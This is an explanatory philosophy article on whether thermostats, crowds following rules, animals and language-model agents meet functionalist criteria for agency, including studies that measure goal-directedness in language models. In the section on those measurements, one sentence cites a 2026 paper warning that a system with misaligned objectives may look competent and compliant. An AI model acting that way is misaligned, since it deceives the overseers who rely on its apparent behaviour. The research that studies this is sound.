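# Extra conditions proposed to tighten functionalist criteria for agency

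## Three conditions for agency and the systems that meet them too easily

In philosophy, an agent is something that acts in order to bring about a result, which a stone rolling downhill does not do. Adult humans are the standard example. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists also apply the word to animals, companies, robots and computer programs, and they need a criterion for these harder cases. Under the widely used functionalist criteria, a system is an agent, roughly, if it has something like beliefs, something like goals and a capacity to act on both. If these conditions are read loosely, household thermostats and crowds of people following written rules meet them, so a number of authors have proposed extra conditions to exclude such systems.

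Functionalism, in the philosophy of mind, is the view that a state is a belief, a desire or a pain because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines that role by the state's causal relations to sensory stimulation, other mental states and behaviour, so an android without neurons could be in pain if one of its states had the right causes and effects. A functionalist account of agency applies this idea to whole systems rather than single mental states.

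### The conditions and the bottle-righting robot

Christian List and Philip Pettit set out an influential version in their 2011 book *Group Agency*, where they needed a general notion of an agent in order to argue that companies, courts and states can be agents in their own right. List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), restated it. An intentional agent, on this definition, is an entity in some environment that meets at least three conditions:

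1. It has representational states, which carry its "beliefs" about the way things are.
2. It has motivational states, which carry its "desires" or "goals" about the way things should be.
3. It can interact with its environment on the basis of both, and so pursue its goals in line with its beliefs.

List gives the example of going to the kitchen to get tea. His belief that there is tea there and his desire for tea together explain why he goes.

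Pauer-Studer, in *A Constitutive Account of Group Agency*, says the 2011 book presents the three conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient, so that anything meeting them is an agent and nothing else is. List's later wording is more cautious because it includes "at least". If the conditions were only necessary, a thermostat could meet them without being an agent. But List also infers that animals, robots and organised collectives can be agents because they can meet the conditions, which follows only if the conditions are sufficient. It is therefore fair to test them as a complete criterion.

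The motivating example in the 2011 book is a robot, which Pettit (2023) describes in *Five elements of group agency*. The robot's one goal is to make objects on a flat surface, such as a table top, stand upright. Receptors continually scan the glasses, cups and bottles on the table and register whether each is standing or lying on its side. When a bottle is down, the robot drives over, grasps it and levers it up, adjusting these movements to the bottle's size, shape, distance and direction.

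The robot easily meets all three conditions. Its representation is the state that its receptors produce, its motivation is the standing disposition to change a bottle from "lying down" to "upright", and its wheels, grasping mechanism and levers give it the capacity to act. Pettit allows the representations to be of various kinds. He also allows the robot to make mistakes. Odd lighting can mislead it about where a bottle is, and it may knock a bottle at the table's edge to the floor. He requires it to be reliable in normal circumstances, both in forming representations and in acting on them.

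### Reading a thermostat as an agent

The same three steps apply to a wall thermostat set to 20 degrees. It switches the heating on when the room falls to 19, switches it off at 21, and changes nothing in between.

A thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as the room cools or warms, and the strip's position determines what the device does next. One range of positions functions as a belief that the room is too cold, another as a belief that it is too warm, and the range in between as a belief that the temperature is right. The strip can also misrepresent the room's temperature. If a lamp under the thermostat warms the metal in a freezing room, the heating will stay off. Philosophers often treat this possibility of error as a mark of representation.

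The thermostat's dial supplies the motivational state. Turning it from 20 to 16 degrees changes the thermostat's behaviour, even though the strip still registers the same room temperature. A person's wants and beliefs are similarly separable, since two people who agree that there is tea in the kitchen may differ over whether to fetch it.

The third condition is a capacity to act on both states, and the device meets it just by working normally. The strip closes an electrical contact, the boiler fires, the room warms, the strip bends back and the contact opens. The device's behaviour depends on both the strip and the dial, and it brings the room towards the temperature on the dial.

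The three conditions do not require beliefs to involve concepts or to be connected with thousands of other beliefs, as human beliefs are. A thermostat has no concept of cold and no view about the weather outside, and it may well be right to deny that it has beliefs for that reason. But List puts "beliefs" and "desires" in inverted commas, and Pettit leaves the kind of representation open, so anyone who wants to exclude the thermostat on this ground has to state what a representation or a goal must be beyond its bare causal role. Pettit does add one such requirement, purposive flexibility, which is the pursuit of a goal by different behaviour across significantly different circumstances.

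### Block's China brain

The other troublesome cases are systems made up of people. The American philosopher Ned Block published the most famous of these thought experiments in 1978. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's retelling, the population of China agrees to duplicate Block's own functional organisation for a time. An artificial body replaces his. Its sensors send signals to the population, people pass messages to one another by satellite, and the resulting messages move the body.

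In the usual retelling, each person does the job of one neuron. She has a two-way radio, a list of people who may call her and a list of people she may call. If she gets enough calls within a certain interval, she calls everyone on the second list; otherwise she waits. She need not know what the body is doing, or even that it exists. Block is said to have chosen China because its population was close to the number of neurons in a brain. Current estimates put that number at about 86 billion, some sixty times the population of China, but the argument does not depend on the ratio.

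Block meant the case as an objection to functionalism. The nation-plus-body would have states with the same causes and effects as his pains and perceptions, but he argued that none of those states would feel like anything, apart from whatever the individual people felt. If so, a state can have the full functional role of pain without being painful, and functionalism leaves something out. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) makes the broader point that the presence of homunculi, little people who run the system from inside, can be a reason to deny that the whole has a mind. The original target was functionalism about mental states, especially conscious experience, rather than accounts of agency.

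A reader whom Block has persuaded about pain has no immediate reason to deny that the nation acts. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2018) accepts that real organisations are agents but tentatively argues that they lack consciousness. A system's parts can also be agents without this counting, on the face of it, against the system's own agency. Pettit observes that ant colonies and beehives act for discernible goals as a single animal does, although we think of each ant and each bee as an agent too. Using the China brain against a criterion of agency therefore requires a second intuition, that the nation as a whole wants nothing and does nothing, whether or not it feels anything, and this intuition is arguably less firm than Block's.

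### Three systems run by people

"A crowd of people following rules" covers systems that have very little in common beyond the people. Three of them need separate names.

The simplest example is a crowd that follows a thermostat's rule. A hundred people stand in a hall, each with a thermometer and a flag. Their instructions are to raise the flag when the temperature falls to 19 degrees and lower it when the temperature reaches 21. Another person opens the hot-water valve when more than half the flags are up and closes it when fewer than half are. The flags replace the thermostat's metal strip, and the temperatures in the instructions replace its dial. On the loose reading, the crowd has the goal of a warm hall, even if every person in it would prefer the hall cold.

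A second crowd executes a lookup table. The table comes from Block's 1981 paper, which describes a machine that holds typed conversations. Block supposes that a large and clever team writes down every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and in which at least one side talks sense. The list is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of typable words. The machine only looks up replies in this list. When a judge types sentence A, it finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, it picks one of the conversations that begin with A, B, C and prints its fourth sentence.

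If the judge had only a thousand sentences to choose from at each turn, twenty turns would give 1,000^20, or 10^60, different histories. Block needs the machine to be possible only in principle. He also extends the idea from talk to action. If a robot's sense organs deliver information in small enough discrete steps, the number of possible input histories in a given time is again finite, and the programmers can store a sensible movement for each. He concludes that such a machine has the intelligence of a toaster, and that the wit in its replies belongs to the people who wrote them. If clerks with shelves of binders replaced the machine, the result would be a population-run lookup-table system.

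Whether this system meets the three conditions depends on how one reads "has a state". If the right behaviour is enough, the system has all the beliefs and desires of the character whose replies the programmers imagined, an "Aunt Bertha" in Block's example. If the conditions require identifiable inner states, the system meets them at best partly. The clerks keep track of the conversation so far, which might count as a representation, but no part of the system works like the thermostat's dial, which one can adjust to change the goal without changing the beliefs.

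The faithful copy is the China brain itself, in which a population reproduces the whole functional organisation of a human brain, with a body attached.

| Population-run system | What the people do | Behaves like a human | Has a human's inner organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat's rule | Raise and lower flags, open a valve | No | No |
| Lookup table | Find the history so far, read out the stored response | Yes | No |
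| Faithful copy | Each do the work of one part of a brain | Yes | Yes |

### The copy argument

The faithful copy limits what any functionalist criterion can exclude, no matter how many conditions its defenders add. Let C be a proposed condition on agency.

1. C concerns functional organisation only. So if two systems have the same functional organisation, either both meet C or neither does.
2. A certain human, H, meets C.
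3. A certain population-run system, P, is a faithful copy of H, and so has the same functional organisation as H.
4. Therefore P meets C.

The argument is valid whether C is as undemanding as "responds to its surroundings" or as demanding as "reflects on its own reasons". If H satisfies C because of how its inner states are related to one another, P satisfies C too.

In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers gives the best defence of the view that interesting mental conditions are of the kind that step 1 describes. He defines a system's causal topology as the pattern of interaction among its parts, regardless of what the parts are made of or how the connections work. A property is an organisational invariant if every change that preserves the causal topology also preserves the property. Such changes include moving the system, stretching it, or replacing a neuron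 with a chip that has the same inputs and outputs. Most properties are not organisational invariants. An aeroplane on the ground can keep its causal topology but is no longer flying, and a stomach rebuilt piece by piece in metal would at some point stop digesting. But Chalmers argues that their place in a pattern of causes makes belief, learning and perception what they are, so any system with the same pattern also has them.

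He needs a further and more contested argument for conscious experience. The copy argument does not need it if beliefs and goals are defined by their causal roles, but not everyone accepts that they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists John Searle and Galen Strawson among the philosophers who hold that there is something it is like to have a thought. On that view, Block's doubts about pain also apply to belief and desire.

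Chalmers makes an exception for properties that depend partly on the environment. Someone who knows that it is raining ceases to know it if we move her to a place where it is dry, even if nothing in her brain changes. Some philosophers hold that the content of a belief also depends on surroundings. Step 3 therefore has to cover the copy's relations to a world as well as its brain, and providing those relations is one purpose of the artificial body. People with radios are also much slower than neurons, so a body under their control would react too slowly to catch a ball. The argument therefore assumes either that the people work fast enough or that the world is slowed down to match them.

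Of the other two crowds, the hall of people with flags is organised roughly like a thermostat in the relevant respects, so a functional condition that a thermostat fails will generally exclude the hall too. The clerks with binders implement a lookup table. If a condition concerns only behaviour, an argument of the same form shows that a lookup-table system with human behaviour must meet it. A condition on how the system produces its behaviour can exclude the clerks while remaining purely functional, because they are organised quite differently from a brain.

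So a purely functional condition can exclude the people who execute a thermostat's rule but not the faithful copy. To exclude the copy too, an author must restrict something besides organisation, such as what the parts may be or where the goals came from.

### Testing a condition from both sides

A criterion overgenerates if it counts as agents things that seem not to be agents, and undergenerates if it leaves out things that seem to be agents. The thermostat and the two simpler crowds test for overgeneration. They cannot be the only tests, because adding a condition can only shrink the set of agents or leave it unchanged, and a condition strict enough to exclude every thermostat may also exclude many animals.

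Block illustrates this second danger with an example. Suppose we meet Martians whose behaviour is indistinguishable from ours. We trade with them, read their journals and enjoy their films, and then psychologists on both sides discover that Martian minds work by quite different mechanisms from ours. Block says it would be crude human chauvinism to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent. A condition on agency that described human psychology too closely would be chauvinistic in the same way.

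Four less exotic cases serve to test for undergeneration:

- A bee, with about a million neurons, finds its way to flowers and back to the hive. It is the simplest animal of the four cases.
- A rat learns what to do for food, and psychologists have had a century of practice in finding out what exactly it has learned.
- An infant under one year reaches for a toy and protests when someone takes it away, but has no language in which to give reasons and probably no view about its own beliefs.
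- A language-model agent is a computer program built around a large language model, a system trained on great quantities of text. It receives a task in words, chooses actions such as running code or opening a web page, reads the results and carries on until it finishes or gives up.

The rat and the infant are the firmest of these cases, and a condition that excluded them would need a very good argument. The language-model agent is included to test whether a condition depends on what a system can do or on how closely the system resembles an organism. It can carry out long and difficult tasks, but its history and construction are unlike those of any animal.

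These verdicts are disputed. Some authors accept the thermostat as a minimal agent, or at least accept that it has a few beliefs and a goal. They point out that thermostats measure temperature by many different mechanisms, but a description in terms of "too cold", "too warm" and a preferred temperature fits them all and helps in finding faults. On their view, the original criteria did not admit too many systems, and the extra conditions sort agents into grades. Functionalists have also consistently accepted the faithful copy. Block reports the reply that if I found out my best friend was run by homunculi, I should have no reason to think him any less intelligent. Daniel Dennett has attributed the contrary intuition partly to prejudice against creatures with odd shapes and slow reactions.

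Others, including Pauer-Studer, set much stricter conditions. For her, even the bottle-righting robot is not an agent in the full sense. She says a functional account explains its movements, but we can credit it with beliefs and desires only metaphorically. In her view, agency requires asking whether one has a reason to act on a desire. Applied strictly, this condition would exclude infants as well as robots, though "in the full sense" leaves room for a lesser kind of agency.

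List counts robots as possible agents but remarks that some weaker artificial systems might be better seen as advanced tools. His examples of limited systems include a robotic floor cleaner. Yet a floor cleaner that maps a room and steers around the chairs seems to meet the three conditions about as well as a machine that stands bottles upright. If one is an agent and the other a tool, we cannot tell why from the three conditions.

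## Pursuing a goal robustly when circumstances change

On the loose reading, the thermostat and the bottle-righting robot both have a goal, but the robot seems to do more to reach it. It approaches a bottle from any side and grips a tall one differently from a short one. An obvious extra condition is that an agent must keep pursuing its goal when circumstances change. It is hard to say which changes matter, since almost anything with a stable state can withstand a few.

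### Persistence and plasticity

This idea is older than the functionalist criteria. In the 1940s Norbert Wiener and other founders of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals, tried to explain purpose without appealing to minds. Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel developed versions of the idea over the following decades. On these accounts, a goal-directed system has two signs. Its behaviour is plastic if it can reach the goal from different starting points or by different paths, and persistent if it adjusts, within limits, when something pushes it off course. A standard example is the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. When the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys adjust how fast they remove water and its muscles adjust how fast they release it, until the concentration returns to that level.

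A thermostat shows both plasticity and persistence. It will bring a room to 20 degrees from 5 or from 15, and if someone opens a window it keeps the boiler on for longer. Nagel would have accepted this result because, as Okasha (2022) explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, he wanted an account that covered people, organisms incapable of intentions and inanimate systems alike. More recently, Tugby, in *Teleology*, calls thermostats and snake plants "arguably" goal-directed, but he does not take every goal-directed system to be a purposeful agent. So one can grant that the thermostat has a goal and still deny that it is an agent, but then something besides persistence and plasticity has to distinguish agents from other goal-directed systems.

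The two signs also admit things that have no goal at all. A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from wherever one drops it, and rolls back after a nudge. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that independent variables govern the system. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, goes through the possible meanings of this requirement and finds a counterexample to each:

- If any two independent variables will do, a pendulum on a rubber band passes, because both gravity and the temperature of the band affect its swing.
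- If there must be two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum above a magnet passes.
- If the restoring forces must also be coordinated, the kidneys and muscles fail, since each responds only to the blood.

Nagel's last version required the system's own structure, and not just the laws of nature, to produce the balance between disturbance and correction. His example was the Watt governor, a spinning device whose arms spread as a steam engine speeds up and so regulate the engine. If the governor is unhooked, the spread of its arms no longer depends on the engine's speed. But the bowl also passes this test, because the marble no longer comes back if the bowl's sides are cut off. Bedau blames these failures on the attempt to define goals without mentioning value. Nagel's last version also does not exclude a thermostat, since it regulates a room only while it is wired to a boiler.

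### Purposive flexibility

Pettit's requirement of purposive flexibility is more demanding because the circumstances must differ significantly. He introduces it to exclude the sunflower, which reliably turns to face the sun. A sunflower has something like a goal and moves in ways that achieve it, but it only has to adjust to the angle of the sun, and he thinks that intuitively this is not enough variation. The robot meets the requirement, even though it has just one goal, because it adjusts to the size, shape, distance and direction of each bottle.

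He applies the same test to groups. Some people on a beach see a child drowning. Each wants to save the child, nobody is able or willing to go in alone, and it is obvious to all of them that they could form a chain into the water. They do so and rescue the child. They have acted together, but in his view they are not a group agent. If there had been a life raft on the beach, or if the same people had been hiking and had seen the child on a crumbling cliff edge, nothing in the way the group is organised would settle what it would have done. We could only guess what plan the individuals would have come up with.

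A firm is different because it has procedures for making plans. If a supplier fails or a competitor cuts its prices, the procedures determine who decides and on what basis, and they keep working when staff leave. So there is a fact, though not always a precise one, about how the firm would change its attitudes and actions in situations that never arise. Pettit adds that these must be situations the firm is organised to cope with.

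This account explains the beach case well but is less clear about the thermostat. The thermostat's construction settles what it would do at any temperature, so it lacks the beach group's fault. If it fails, it must be because its circumstances do not vary enough, and the only guidance on how much variety is enough is that it must be intuitively significant. The proviso about range does not help, because every system, even a sunflower, copes with the situations it is organised to cope with. The required range therefore has to be determined in some other way.

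Counting behaviours ranks the systems in the wrong order, since the sunflower can point in many directions and the thermostat can only switch a boiler on or off. A better measure is the number of features of a situation that the system registers and that affect what it does. The sunflower and the thermostat have one each, and the robot has at least four. A bee, a rat and an infant pass easily on this measure, but so does a building's climate controller that measures humidity, outdoor temperature, sunlight and the number of people in each room, and adjusts fans, blinds and radiators accordingly. This may be acceptable, because it is hard to see why such a controller should be less of an agent than a machine that picks up bottles. In that case, requiring purposive flexibility excludes simple thermostats but not complicated ones.

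The flag-raising crowd in the hall responds only to temperature, so it fails this condition, as does the device it imitates. The clerks with binders are harder to exclude. Their table contains a sensible response to the life raft, the cliff edge and every other situation its writers could foresee, so if the clerks operate a body, it will behave as flexibly as a person. Pettit does say that a group agent needs attitudes and habits of inference that form a connected web. The binders contain no such web, because changing the response on one page leaves every other page as it was. But this requirement concerns how the system produces its flexible behaviour, and it goes well beyond anything he asks of the robot.

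### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a sharper test, under which an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is the rule, explicit or not, that maps what a system has observed to what it does. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. By contrast, a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

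Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can choose to go left or right, but the floor is icy. With probability p = 0.75 it ends up where it meant to go, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it goes right and the cheese is there, or if it slips left and the cheese is there instead:

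pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Choosing left succeeds with the remaining probability, 0.30, so the mouse should go right. If the experimenter then starts putting the cheese on the left most of the time, so that q = 0.1, and gives the mouse time to find out, the two probabilities swap and the mouse should go left. It should also go left if the cheese stays on the right but the ice gets so bad that the mouse usually ends up on the side it did not choose.

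| Chance of going the chosen way (p) | Chance that the cheese is on the right (q) | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

If the mouse's choices follow this pattern, it chooses a direction because of where that direction leads. A clockwork mouse that always ran right would do equally well in the first and last rows and badly in the middle two.

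The same method can identify the mouse's goal. Suppose the experimenter hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops caring how slippery the floor is, it had valued its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into an algorithm. It uses data on how each part of a system responds to changes in the others to label some variables as decisions and others as what those decisions are meant to achieve. They prove that the labels are correct under five assumptions, one of which is that every agent maximises expected utility whatever the experimenter changes. Real mice do not do this, so the proof covers ideal agents, though the informal definition can still apply to a mouse that adapts slowly and imperfectly.

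The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. The mouse must be aware of the change, so in practice it needs repeated trials under the new conditions. If the experimenter moved the cheese once, without warning, even a perfect agent would go the wrong way.

A system can cope with changed circumstances but not with changes in the effects of its actions. The bottle-righting robot's circumstances change whenever someone puts down a new bottle, and it handles every bottle with one fixed program. But suppose a mechanic crosses the wires to its wheels, so that the command to turn left turns it right. Unless its makers have given it a way to detect the fault, the robot has purposive flexibility but fails the causal test, because it will drive away from every bottle it tries to approach.

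### Thermostats and the people who design them

Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a thermostat by imagining that someone replaces the heater with a machine that cools the room. When the temperature falls to 19 degrees, the thermostat switches the machine on as before. The room gets colder, so the thermostat's metal strip never bends back to switch the machine off. The thermostat has not adapted, so by their definition it is not an agent.

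They then consider the thermostat together with the process that created it. This larger system counts as an agent because it does adapt. If the designers had known that the machine would cool the room, the designers would have built a thermostat with the opposite rule. They draw the same distinction in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. The training process is an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. The finished policy generally is not an agent, because its parameters no longer change after training. They regard this as an insight about simple agents, which often owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever made them.

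The thermostat and its designer together pass the test partly because the system includes a designer. Similarly, a plumber who chose a rock to fit a pipe would have chosen a bigger rock for a wider pipe, so the plumber and rock together also adapt, but nobody would conclude that the rock is an agent. Considering the wider system helps explain why the device does what it does. But for deciding whether the device itself is an agent, what matters is whether it passes on its own, and it doesn't. The crowd with flags also fails. If the hot-water pipe in the hall started to carry cold water, people who followed their instructions exactly would leave the valve open. Some might notice and ignore the instructions, but they would then be adapting as individuals.

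### The cost for innate behaviour

Animals also do many things by fixed rules. In the 1940s the biologist Roger Sperry rotated the eyes of frogs by 180 degrees. When he held a lure above them, they lunged downwards. Their strikes now had the opposite of the usual effect, as steps do for the mouse on very slippery ice, but the frogs never learned to correct the mistake. On the causal test, neither a frog striking at a fly nor a thermostat switching on a boiler is acting as an agent.

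Biologists have long had terms for the difference between behaviour of this kind and behaviour that experience can change. According to Okasha, Ernst Mayr distinguished closed programs, which consist of genetically hard-wired instructions, from open programs, which acquired information can modify. Mayr thought that most complex animal behaviour came from open programs. The causal test separates the two kinds of behaviour, whereas Mayr called both goal-directed, even a bacterium's movement towards oxygen.

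The frog's strike could pass the test if the test also covered the process that created it, since natural selection would change the strike over many generations if it stopped catching flies. But the thermostat would then pass too, because engineers could redesign it. Without the creation process, both fail, so the test gives no reason to treat the frog's strike and the thermostat differently.

A more promising reply is that adaptation comes in degrees and happens at different speeds. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out that a person who is cold puts on a coat, while a species may grow thicker fur over evolutionary time. They borrow a scale from Daniel Dennett, on which creatures adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning or by learning from others. If we require adaptation within the system's own lifetime, the rat passes because it can learn to use new routes and levers, and the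 bee passes because it learns which flowers currently have nectar. Infants a few months old also pass, since they kick more when kicking moves a mobile and stop when it no longer does. The thermostat still fails. The test applies to one decision at a time, so a person is an agent when she crosses a room but not when her knee jerks. Similarly, the frog fails when it strikes but may pass for other behaviour.

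This is acceptable if the frog can learn in some part of its behavior. But under the condition, an animal whose behavior was entirely innate would not be an agent, however well it hunted. Readers who find that absurd have a good reason to reject the condition.

Whether an organism pursues its goal robustly may also depend on which goal we ascribe to it. Okasha discusses Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that move up and down each day. Experiments with artificial lamps show that they are keeping the light around them roughly constant. This probably benefits them because of something that goes with the light level, such as safety from predators. If predators moved into the dimmer water, the plankton would presumably still follow the light and be eaten. Their behaviour would still achieve constant light, but if we took their goal to be safety, it would have failed to adapt to the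 change.

### Frozen models that learn from a prompt

Language-model agents plainly adjust to changes, even though their parameters are frozen too and the verdict on trained policies would therefore seem to apply to them. If a user tells an agent that the "delete" command on her computer now only moves files to an archive, it will look for another way to free up disk space. It can also discover the change itself by trying the command and reading the result. MacDermott and colleagues place language models on the highest level of Dennett's scale because the models learn a great deal from human writing during training and people can teach them more in the prompt.

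Whether the policy has changed depends on what we call the policy. If it is the whole function from everything in the model's input so far to its next action, it stays the same, and the message about the command is just a new input. But by that definition nothing adapts, because a learning mouse also follows some rule that maps its entire history of trials to a choice, and perhaps the laws of neurophysiology fix such a rule for each of us. The test gives the right answer about the mouse only if it concerns whether a narrower rule, the one that guides action now, changes in response to evidence about the effects of action. A language model passes this version of the test whenever it receives the evidence and responds sensibly. A frozen policy fails if it cannot take in such evidence or does nothing with it.

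Once we accept this, two other systems also qualify. The first is the clerks' lookup table. Some of its histories contain signs that actions have started to have different effects, and its writers will have supplied a fitting response to each. The second is a thermostat with an added timer and switch, which reverses its rule if the room has become colder after ten minutes of heating. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, this thermostat will adapt. It can adapt to only one change, while a person can adapt to thousands, but this is again a difference in number, as it was with the sunflower.

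MacDermott and colleagues propose to measure the difference rather than look for a threshold. They would record how quickly a system adapts, how well it then performs compared with the best it could have done, and how many changes in its environment and changes of goal it can handle. The reversing thermostat would score near the bottom on the last two measures, and a rat would score far higher. This is a sensible way to compare agents, but it leaves open where agency begins.

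### Measurements on language models

A system may also fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability, and a measure of how robustly it pursues the goal should allow for that. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score compares the model's average result with the averages it would get by acting randomly and by making full use of its abilities.

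goal-directedness = (actual − random) ÷ (full use of abilities − random)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. If random choices give 15 centimetres on average, its measuring skills would allow 17, and it builds 16, it scores 0.5. A model with poor skills can still score 1 if it does as well as those skills allow.

To find out what a model could do, the researchers gave it each part of the task separately. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and every measurement had a random error of about a tenth of the block's height, so a careful builder would measure each block several times and take the average. In one task the model only had to estimate the height of a single block. The researchers simulated 10,000 towers built with the same errors the model made, and compared them with the towers it built when measuring was just the first step. They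 tested eight models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in March and April 2025, with three, four or five blocks and thirty runs of each.

No model clearly made full use of its abilities when it had to gather information first, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, then built a poor tower without doing so.

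Two of the tasks directly test robustness. In the first, the model had to plan two towers of nearly equal height and then build them, while the program replaced one action in five with a random one and, just as often, inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. No model did this perfectly, but the same two leading models scored very high, meaning they carried out the plan about as well as they could carry out instructions in isolation. In the second, a tower of up to fifteen blocks collapsed at a preset height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Models with higher scores on the other tasks were generally more willing to rebuild, except among the Gemini models. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still performed well below its abilities.

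These models are several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. A low score is also hard to interpret, because Everitt and colleagues measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. They note that companies may also train models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early may therefore be pursuing brevity quite robustly. Conversely, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with misaligned objectives may still look competent and compliant.

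A high score is not evidence of agency. A working thermostat would score close to 1 because it makes full use of the very few abilities it has. The measure is informative about systems that we already have other reasons to treat as agents.

In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, Jia (2026) addresses the more basic worry that the plans and memories a language-model agent writes down might not influence what it does. In his main test, the model reads about a situation and gives one of six responses: choose option A, choose option B, veto, defer, recall an earlier commitment, or mark the case as invalid. Jia fixes the correct response in advance, hides it from the model, and then alters either the information that should decide the matter or an irrelevant detail. A well-bound agent changes its response only when the deciding information changes. Across 57,816 scored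 responses from seven datasets, agents with explicit records of reasons, memories and prohibitions did better in every dataset than versions with key components removed or with more randomness.

Removing only the decisive information gave the clearest result. The average accuracy of one model with 32 billion parameters fell from 0.998 to 0.037. The strength of the binding also helped predict success at a practical task, in which six models read 300 reports of software faults and had to identify the files that needed fixing. A statistical predictor that used the models' confidence, among other things, had an AUC of 0.873, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Adding the binding score raised this to 0.935.

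Jia is right not to claim that the models are agents. Even a thermostat shows causal binding, since its switching follows the state of its metal strip, ignores the colour of the walls, and goes wrong if the strip is removed. Causal binding is evidence that a system meets the third functionalist condition, a capacity to act on its states, but it is not evidence of robust pursuit and can even work against it. In a smaller experiment, Jia gave GPT-5.4 mini a decisive field from a different event, and the model followed it in 95.8 per cent of cases. An agent that cared about getting the answer right would have noticed the mismatch. Adding a simple check that deferred whenever the field came from the wrong event cut the figure to 3.3 per cent.

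### Robust pursuit and running a computation

All these tests concern what a system would do if things were different. Philosophers of computation impose the same kind of requirement for a different purpose, and the two are easy to confuse. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a fixed number of states. He chose how to label the object's states after they had occurred. Suppose a rock passes through four physical states in four minutes, and a machine's states go A, B, A, B. If we label the rock's first and third states "A" and its second and fourth "B", the rock has run the machine.

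David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that such labels fit only what actually happened. He argued that a system implements a computation only if it would also have gone through the right states after starting in a different state or receiving a different input. He added that, for complex computations, the states must have separate parts that affect one another in the right way, because otherwise a clock and a dial with cleverly chosen labels could meet the requirement.

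Requiring robust pursuit of a goal would exclude some populations. Suppose the nation in Block's thought experiment controls its artificial body for a day while someone records every radio call. The next day, each person follows a timetable, making the same calls at the same moments without listening to anyone. The body walks to the table and reaches for a cup, as before. But if someone has moved the cup, the hand misses it, and if one person falls asleep, her neighbours still make their calls. The people are replaying a computation rather than carrying it out. They also have no robust goal, because nothing they do depends on what happens to the body.

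The thermostat with the cooler meets one requirement but not the other. It still implements its small computation, since it follows its rule and would have followed it at any other temperature, but the room freezes. A pocket calculator likewise implements arithmetic without pursuing any goal. The clerks implement a lookup table, since they would have turned to a different page for a different input, but they do not implement the computation of the brain whose behaviour they reproduce.

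A population that does the brain's work in real time meets both requirements. When the cup moves, the calls between people change and the hand follows the cup. If the cup became slippery, the nation would learn to grip it harder, provided that the person it copies would have learned to do so. The copy argument implies that no stricter standard of robustness would make a difference, because the nation can handle any change that person can handle.

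## Requiring that goals and beliefs improve prediction

Some philosophers have proposed that a system is an agent only if ascribing goals and beliefs to it improves our predictions or explanations. This condition excludes a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl after a nudge. We can already predict its path from gravity and the shape of the bowl, and supposing that it wants to be at the bottom doesn't improve the prediction. People do meet the condition. If I know that a colleague wants to catch the 5.15 train, I can predict where she will be at 5.10, whereas a prediction from the physics of her body would be too complicated to be practical.

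### The intentional stance

The best-known version comes from Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), which distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its material constitution and the laws of nature, as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but predicting what it will do when full of liquid helium requires the physical stance. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act to further its desires in light of its beliefs.

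Dennett counts anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts "reliably and voluminously" as a believer in the fullest sense. In a later formulation, which List quotes, he says the system must be "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance".

The word "usefully" excludes the lectern in Dennett's lecture room, because the intentional stance doesn't improve our predictions about it. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and so correctly predict that it will not move. But we already knew that, and we chose the belief and the desire to fit.

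The word "voluminously" counts against the thermostat but doesn't quite exclude it. Dennett is willing to grant a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, and even fewer desires. He calls it as degenerate a case as could hold our attention for more than a moment. One reason is that it has so little connection to the world. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to different equipment, so nothing in the mechanism itself makes its states about temperature.

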